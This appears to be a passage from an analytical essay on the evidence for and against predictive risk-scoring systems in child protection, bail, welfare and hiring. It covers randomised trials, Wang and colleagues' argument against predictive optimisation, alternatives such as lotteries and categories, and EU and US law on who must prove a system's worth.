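None of these cases had a comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without the system. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool like Allegheny County's. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children reported to child protection.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, from a model trained to predict removal from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a less than 0.5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The model had an AUC of 0.76 and relied mostly on the family's history with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which only the workers had heard. The workers noted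 the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but were free to ignore it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency did not control. They built one index from six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure.

| Outcome | Without the tool | Effect of the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
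| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

This is the best evidence that a predictive tool has helped the people decided about, but it is not overwhelming. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them or the focus on the worst 1%. The total number of relevant hospital visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.10. There was no detectable change in removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large one. The team that built the tool belongs to the research programme that produced the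 trial.

Workers with the tool chose differently among children with similar scores, but they did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards high scores. When they had the tool, the children they chose not to investigate later came to less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Notes from the meetings may explain why, since workers with the tool wrote more often about who had custody and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from searching through old files, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

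Human overrides accounted for much of the tool's usefulness in this trial. Among children with the top score whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above with it, so workers who could see a high score were usually right when they set it aside. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule would have done no better than workers who had the tool. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the tool did.

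The results on race are less certain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap largely disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups also narrowed, but chance could explain the change. Grimon and Mills reported this narrowing as highly significant in earlier drafts because of a software error they have since corrected.

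In the trial, a tool that predicted removal from home probably prevented some injuries, even though removal is a flawed proxy for maltreatment. But people treated the score as one piece of information, so the trial is weak support for a system in which the score alone determines the decision.

### What is known about Allegheny County

Allegheny County gives its scores more authority than Colorado did. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* that reports with the highest scores are investigated by default. A worker who disagrees has to override the default, whereas a worker in Colorado could ignore the score.

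The evidence on the effects is mixed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' own *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that the tool and the policies introduced with it may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure. Grimon and Mills cite two studies, one of them later work by Rittenhouse and colleagues, that found racial gaps in the agency's interventions narrowed after it adopted such tools. The effects on children's welfare were less clear.

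These studies compare periods or groups without random assignment, so other changes at the agency could account for part of the result. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Colorado tool and its predecessor in Allegheny. A racial gap can shrink because an agency investigates fewer Black families whose children are safe, which benefits those families, or because it overlooks more Black children in danger, which harms those children. To distinguish these, researchers need to know what happened to the children nobody visited.

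Grimon and Mills mention one other randomised trial of a similar tool, by Fitzpatrick and others. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in which families were investigated. The pandemic disrupted it, and randomisation was by team and day, so a family reported twice could be assigned to both groups. The trial was too small to show whether children were better off.

### Trials of a bail score

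Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The assessment produces a score from a defendant's age and criminal history, along with a recommendation about release. At a random half of first hearings, the court official who set the terms of release could see the score and the recommendation. The official chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no money.

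*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that officials' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows these decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

| Decision | Official saw the score | Official did not |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
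| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes made no detectable difference to what happened afterwards. In the group with scores, 28% of cases led to a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the score sorted defendants poorly, since people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The second is that bail deterred few defendants. They estimate that only about 5% would misbehave with a signature bond but not with bail.

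They conclude that the score caused no harm. That seems right on average, but it understates the harm to people who scored 5. Of every 100 such people, 13 more had to find money for bail because the official had seen the score. If bail could deter 5% of those 13 from misconduct, it prevented less than one case, and the other 12 or so had to find the money without any benefit to public safety. People with low scores got cash bail less often, so the score moved a burden from one group of defendants to another without making anyone safer.

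When officials in Dane County disagreed with an algorithm's bail recommendation, they were usually more lenient. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Officials' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in 25% when they had. In about 70% of the disagreements, the recommendation was cash bail and the official chose a signature bond.

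Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results that decisions based on the score alone could have had, since no court had decided cases that way. For missed court dates and violent crime, such decisions would have been wrong more often than the officials' decisions, whether or not the officials had seen the score. In particular, they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

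Imai and colleagues report a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from the paperwork, without a hearing. When the score's recommendation was release without bail, judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the score and about 72% of the time if they had. The judges were harsher than the score, so an override usually meant that a defendant had to pay. Whether human discretion protects people from a score therefore depends on whether the humans would have been more lenient than the score.

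Without a controlled trial, people can easily credit or blame a risk score for effects that other changes caused. New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with a risk assessment in 2017, and Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then. They caution that jurisdictions tend to introduce such tools alongside other reforms, such as changes in how prosecutors work. In Dane County, where only the score changed, the number of days people spent in jail stayed about the same.

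### People nobody follows up

Most of the known harm comes from wrong flags that led to punishment or suspicion, because these leave evidence. HMRC took more than 22,500 calls from claimants in its scheme, which alerted it to the problem. People whom a model passes over for help usually receive no letter that they could complain about. In the Colorado county, families whom workers decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them.

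Finding harm among people who were passed over requires unusual data. Researchers could show that a cost-based score overlooked sick Black patients only because they had health records for everyone the hospital had scored. Grimon and Mills could count injuries among children nobody had visited because they obtained hospital records for the whole state. Even those records miss much neglect, and they don't show how families who did nothing wrong experience an investigation.

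Employers and lenders rarely have anything comparable. A firm that turns away people who would have done the job well has no record of those mistakes, and the applicants may never find out that a model scored them.

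## Whether predictive optimisation should be presumed illegitimate

Someone who never learns that a model scored them can hardly prove that it harmed them. If critics have to show harm before an institution withdraws a system, a harmful one can stay in use for years. Wang and colleagues would reverse the burden of proof by treating every predictive optimisation system as illegitimate until its developers justify it.

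The question of legitimacy here is whether it is morally justifiable to use an automated method for a decision at all. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, which shares two authors with *Against Predictive Optimization*, puts this question ahead of fairness between groups. For example, making facial analysis equally accurate for every race does not address the objection that a government will use it for repression.

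### The argument in six steps

1. Developers promote these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis.
2. A system that fails to deliver these three things is not legitimate, whatever else legitimacy requires.
3. Seven faults undermine the three claims.
4. The faults come from steps that every such system goes through, and developers cannot repair them without losing what makes the approach attractive.
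5. A new system will therefore probably have the same faults.
6. So developers should have to answer all seven objections before anyone uses their system.

The seven faults are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that the target variable differs from the construct it stands for, that the training data differ from the people scored, that lives are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people cannot effectively contest decisions, and that people game the scores. Wang and colleagues turn these into 27 questions for developers. They leave out objections to whole institutions, such as the case for abolishing pre-trial detention, because a court buying software can dismiss those as beyond its control.

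Developers do sometimes overstate their claims. The creators of the Allegheny child protection tool once described its accuracy as comparable to a mammogram's, and later found that their early estimates were too high because of a flaw in how they separated training data from test data. But the second step makes legitimacy depend partly on how a tool is marketed. A vendor who promised only to do slightly better than a county's present method could keep that promise with a fairly poor model. The county would at least know what it was buying, which is part of what Wang and colleagues want.

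Wang and colleagues have softened their thesis. In the abstract of their February 2023 draft, they wrote that the concerns about predictive optimisation "render it presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the 2024 journal article they wrote that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". The newer phrase was already in the draft's introduction, and the sentence that puts the burden of evidence on developers did not change. On the project's website, they still call such systems "illegitimate by default". The 2024 wording is easier to defend because it is a claim about how well the systems work, not about who has a right to exercise power.

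### What 56 judgements can show

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. They read the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times, a page of results from a technology news site, papers from a 2021 machine learning conference, and descriptions of datasets and prediction contests. They found 47 applications. Not all were in use, since they also counted applications that were only the subject of a contest or a suggestion in an academic paper.

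They then chose eight systems that were widespread, had serious consequences, were still in use and had enough documentation to assess. They checked each system for each of the seven faults, which produced 56 judgements. They called the evidence "concrete" if earlier research had shown the fault in that system, and "partial" if research had shown it in a closely related system or if they supplied the analysis themselves.

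| System | Concrete | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | 6 | 1 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child protection) | 6 | 1 |
| HireVue (hiring) | 3 | 4 |
| Navigate (colleges) | 2 | 5 |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | 2 | 5 |
| ImpactPro (health care) | 2 | 5 |
| Upstart (lending) | 1 | 6 |
| Velogica (life insurance) | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 34 |

More than half of the concrete judgements concern the two systems that researchers have studied most. Wang and colleagues explain that a partial mark often reflects a company's secrecy, not weak evidence. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument circular in places. Velogica, for example, gets a partial mark for limited accuracy because the company has published no accuracy figures. Counting missing evidence against developers makes sense if they already bear the burden of proof, but it can't also be a reason for giving them that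 burden.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Newspapers write about algorithms that cause trouble, and systems are often well documented because critics investigated them. Eight prominent cases can't show what share of all systems have these faults. But the requirement that a system still be in use biased the sample the other way, by excluding systems that institutions had already abandoned as failures.

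The table also records only whether a fault is present, not how large it is. Almost any score can be gamed a little, and almost any proxy is imperfect. The makers of ImpactPro claimed an R² of 0.295 for their cost predictions, and that might be too low for one decision but adequate for another.

Wang and colleagues can reply that their argument doesn't rest on a representative sample, because they derived the faults from the steps of building a model and used the cases to illustrate them. This is a good reply, but it makes the conclusion depend mostly on the fourth step of the argument, about whether developers can repair the faults.

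The four researchers who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* later joined 31 others in writing a working paper that describes a more mixed record. In it, Liu and colleagues ask why some systems produce gains and others don't, and propose judging each one as a policy intervention, by its effects on decisions and outcomes. This approach is compatible with requiring developers to justify each system, but it doesn't suggest that they will usually fail to do so.

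### A licence to drive at any age

Wang and colleagues also appeal to intuition. In the fictional state of West Dakota, teenagers have a high accident rate, so the state replaces its minimum driving age with a model. Applicants must pass a driving test and have a low enough predicted chance of an accident in the next year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers while licensing 10% more teenagers, which would cut accidents per licensed teenager by about 23%.

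Accidents fall at first. But the model favours teenagers from wealthy areas, and it works less well than expected because it was trained on speeding violations and on drivers aged 16 or over. Parents can't plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe and take more risks, which cancels out the gains. Those who fail face bullying, and can't appeal effectively because nobody can tell them why they failed. Wang and colleagues think that this scheme is obviously a bad idea, and that most other uses of predictive optimisation seem better only because people have got used to them.

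The story is persuasive partly because its authors chose an ending in which successful applicants drive so carelessly that the benefit disappears. That need not happen. If the model saved 50 lives a year, many people would find the choice harder. The state could also leave neighbourhoods out of the model and train it on accidents.

Two of the objections still apply after such changes. With an age limit, families can plan around a sixteenth birthday, and anyone can check whether the rule has been applied correctly. The age limit is itself a crude prediction, since it refuses a licence to every careful 15-year-old, but it treats everyone alike, and those it refuses only have to wait. So West Dakota gave up an unusually good rule. A child protection office that receives more reports than it can investigate has no comparable rule to use instead of prediction.

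The story also involves the state, which alone issues driving licences. Car insurers already charge young drivers according to predicted risk, and this causes less outrage, perhaps because customers can try another company and face a higher price instead of a ban. Wang and colleagues accept that such differences matter. They would demand more justification from governments than from private firms, and more where people have little choice, the consequences are severe, or the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. They have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements, although this meets their definition of predictive optimisation.

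### Whether developers can repair the faults

Some repairs work, at least on old records, so the claim that no repair is possible within predictive optimisation is too strong. Replacing cost with chronic illness as the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients whom a health care model selected. Training a child protection model only on families that nobody had investigated made it better at identifying the cases that later ended in foster care. Both repaired models still use machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals, so they count as predictive optimisation.

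Wang and colleagues' narrower claim, that a vendor who turns to causal methods can no longer sell the same product everywhere, is easier to accept. They add that changes such as causal evaluation or simpler models move a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimisation. This point needs care, because if every successful repair took a system out of the category, nothing could count as evidence against their thesis. The remaining claim is that the cheap, portable and fully automatic version tends to have the faults, and a version without them would cost more.

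Unequal errors are a special case because they arise partly from the arithmetic conflict between calibration and equal false alarm rates. A judge who sorts defendants into risk groups faces the same conflict, so it can't be a reason to prefer the judge.

Wang and colleagues respond that people can keep arguing about what fairness requires as they make decisions, whereas a model applies one fixed answer everywhere. This is a real advantage for a committee that discusses its cases, but a smaller one for a judge who decides alone. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that models make discrimination easier to see. Oregon abandoned a child protection tool after critics reported racial disparities in the similar tool in Allegheny County. Researchers would have to collect years of decisions before they could publish a comparable analysis of a caseworker's intuition.

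### What institutions would use instead

An agency that stops using a predictive model still has to make the decision, so the method that would replace the model matters too. Johnson and Zhang call this method the bureaucratic counterfactual. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, they argue that American social services mostly ration help by category, not by giving staff full discretion. They compare categories with predictive models by whether an agency has to state why some people get priority, how power affects the result, and whether people or data determine the rules.

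Housing vouchers show how much room categories leave for unstated preferences. Zhang and Johnson (2023) explain in *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State* that most of the discretion is local. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting priorities as a loose mixture of old ideas about the "deserving poor", ties to the local community and health needs. Even an agency with a clear goal faces difficult trade-offs. In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) used waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to compare ways of allocating public housing. Some did more for tenants' welfare and others reached more of the poorest applicants, so the best choice depended on how much a city values redistribution.

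A questionnaire can have biases too. The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Unhoused Black and Latino People* (2023) reports that a survey used to prioritise homeless people gave Black and Latino people lower priority scores. Case managers could at least argue for someone whose score seemed too low.

The most optimistic comparison comes from Ludwig and colleagues. They divide a policy's benefit to the people affected by its net cost to the government:

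benefit / (cost of the policy − savings to the government)

Ludwig and colleagues base their analysis of bail in New York City on Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate that an algorithm could reduce the number of defendants jailed by about 40%. They assume that judges who see the algorithm's advice would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or about 1,000 fewer people jailed each year. They value each avoided jail stay at $3,200 to the defendant and $34,500 to the city. The city's figure is 20% of the cost of 115 days in jail at $1,500 a day, because most of a jail's costs don't fall when one person leaves. The city would therefore save $34.5 million a year. If the algorithm costs less than that, the government comes out ahead, and Ludwig and colleagues call the return infinite.

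An infinite return is less impressive than it sounds, since a policy that saved the government one dollar could also have one. The saving is also uncertain. Ludwig and colleagues note that the number of jail staff hardly changed as the city's jail population fell. If spending doesn't fall either, the return is no longer infinite, though it could still be good. Ludwig runs the research centre that helped to build the city's new tool, and a formal evaluation of the tool was still in progress in early 2024.

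The early figures do show how poor an existing method can be. On recent data, the city's previous algorithm, from 2003, recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. The new one recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%. A rule that barred every new model until it passed a full evaluation would have kept the older algorithm in use, even though nobody had required it to pass one.

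Ludwig and colleagues limit their claim to carefully designed algorithms aimed at the right goal, so their cases are as selective as those of Wang and colleagues, but in the opposite direction. They say that asking whether algorithms are cost-effective is about as sensible as asking whether drugs are. The same could be said of asking whether algorithms in general are legitimate.

### Whether the public has accepted the claims

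The first step of the argument is that people accept these systems because of what developers promise. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, provide some evidence. In November 2021 they surveyed 4,378 American parents about a school district that had too few tutors and was considering an algorithm to predict which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one of four other methods.

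| Other method | Parents who thought the algorithm fairer |
|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Simple rule | 61% |
| Parents' requests | 56% |
| Counsellors' judgement | 54% |

Despite these majorities, parents' views differed widely by education. 70% of parents with a college degree thought the algorithm was fairer than relying on parents' requests, compared with only 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Many parents explained that they wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most.

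The parents then read that the algorithm lacked earlier records for pupils who often moved, so it had wrongly rated them as low need and never recommended a tutor for them. Most of those who had preferred the algorithm now opposed using it, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or little education. The error was extreme, so a smaller one might have changed fewer minds. Still, the result suggests that people's acceptance depends on whether they believe the scores are right, as Wang and colleagues assume, and that the people least likely to be harmed are the slowest to object.

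### The cost of letting people object

A decision is *contestable* if the person concerned can find out why it was made and get a mistake corrected. Wang and colleagues argue that this requires an explanation of the decision, access to the data and details of the model, and a review that people can use. They found that none of the eight systems met this standard.

Some of the failures were serious. Mistakes in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, which defendants could not challenge. A glitch gave some families in Allegheny County incorrect scores, and the families never knew. Upstart lets rejected applicants upload missing documents, but its model uses more than 1,600 attributes, so an applicant is unlikely to find the one that is wrong. Insurers have found appeals against automated decisions harder to resolve because there is no employee who made the original decision and can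 explain it.

People also need a way to add facts that nobody thought to ask for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software that assessed how much home care people needed. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one man because he had no feet. That software applied written rules, but a statistical model also can't use a fact that its data doesn't record. An explanation should also help people get a different result next time. It may do so if it identifies something they can change, such as how much they owe, rather than their age.

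All this takes staff time, which automation was supposed to save. Suppose a city decides 10,000 benefit claims a year, refuses 3,000, and receives 1,500 appeals.

| Work | Caseworkers decide | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding claims | 10,000 hours | 0 hours |
| Explaining refusals | Included above | 2,000 hours |
| Hearing appeals | 3,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Total | 13,000 hours | 8,000 hours |

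Appeals take twice as long with the model because no caseworker has examined the claim before. In this example, contestability halves the city's expected saving from 10,000 hours to 5,000, not counting the cost of the software. The saving would be larger if fewer people appealed, which gives the city a reason to make appeals difficult.

### Categories, lotteries, simpler models and more places

The most familiar alternative to predictive optimisation is to return to rules based on categories. Wang and colleagues give the example of the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. While supplies were short, states gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could understand the rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come. States could also take into account that health workers had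 earned priority by putting themselves in danger.

Predictions still played a part, because officials knew that the risk of death rose steeply with age. Using age worked well because this one visible attribute predicted the risk so well. Few people would say that any single visible attribute predicts child maltreatment as well. Wang and colleagues concede that groups that are good at lobbying also benefit from categories.

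An agency that uses categories can give each one a share of the places instead of serving the neediest category first. Moon and Guha call this weighted prioritisation. Suppose a city has 80 homes for 100 people in great need and 300 in moderate need. Serving the neediest first houses 80% of the first group and none of the second. Weights of 3 to 1 give the first group 60 homes and the second 20, which houses 60% and about 7%. Everyone then has some chance of a home, but 20 fewer people in great need get one.

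Partial lotteries choose at random among people who pass some minimum standard. In the fictional school district, a strict ranking by score reached 60 of the 150 future leavers, and a lottery among all 1,000 pupils would have reached about 15. Suppose that 90 of the leavers were among the 200 pupils with the highest scores. Choosing 100 of those 200 at random would reach about 45 leavers. The district would miss 15 more leavers than with the strict ranking, but it would no longer have to claim that the hundredth pupil needed help more than the hundred-and-first. It could also test whether the tutoring worked by comparing the pupils who were chosen with those who were not.

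Parents' dislike of even a weighted lottery suggests that it would be hard to persuade people to accept this. Wang and colleagues also doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail, where equal treatment may require more than an equal chance.

Simpler models are easier to explain and to contest. Wang and colleagues report that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, chose simple regression models after finding that more complex ones were only slightly more accurate. But using a simpler model doesn't fix the problem of training it on the wrong target, and credit scores still attract a lot of criticism.

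Adding places would also help, because a programme with room for everyone eligible does not need to rank people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the value of expanding access with the value of better predictions in several statistical models. Later work on German jobseekers found that adding places usually identified more of the people in need than an equal gain in accuracy did. Adding places does not help when the decision imposes a burden such as jail, because the goal is not to jail more people.

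### Who should have to prove what

Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or do other serious harm. This concession is more important than its brief mention suggests, because it means we have to compare the new method with the old one and examine both. They also say that power always needs justification, and this must apply to the power of caseworkers and rule-makers too.

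The comparison with drugs is a better defence of presuming predictive optimisation illegitimate than the table of faults is. Regulators make manufacturers test new drugs before selling them because manufacturers have the information and money to run the tests, while patients can't easily tell whether a drug harmed them. Developers and the people they score are in much the same position. This reason for putting the burden of proof on developers would hold even if most systems worked well and every fault could be repaired.

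These validity problems support a more modest rule than a presumption of illegitimacy. A developer would have to show that a system does better for the people concerned than the method it replaces, and the evidence would have to be stronger for decisions that can jail someone or break up a family. A tutoring scheme might need only a trial period and a working appeals process. Where the present method is doing serious damage, a randomised trial would be better than waiting for certainty, because it protects some people at once and produces the evidence.

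### Where the law puts the burden

European law comes close to presuming that one use of predictive optimisation is illegitimate. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

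The Act permits many other uses but classes them as high-risk, including most systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must document matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight before selling these systems, though in most cases they assess their own compliance. Ceccon and colleagues note that developers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but that the law does not specify how. Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for these uses, so the date in the current Act may have changed.

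American employment law divides the burden of proof between applicants and employers. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a rejected applicant first has to show that a hiring test disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 accept three kinds of evidence: that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a construct important to the job. The first stage is difficult for applicants because they rarely know how a model scored anyone else. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the statute did not change and applicants can still sue.

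An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office puts the burden on federal agencies, which must test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before using it. They must stop using any system that does not comply and, where appropriate, give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies can waive some of these requirements, and the memorandum does not bind the state courts that use COMPAS or the county that runs the Allegheny tool.
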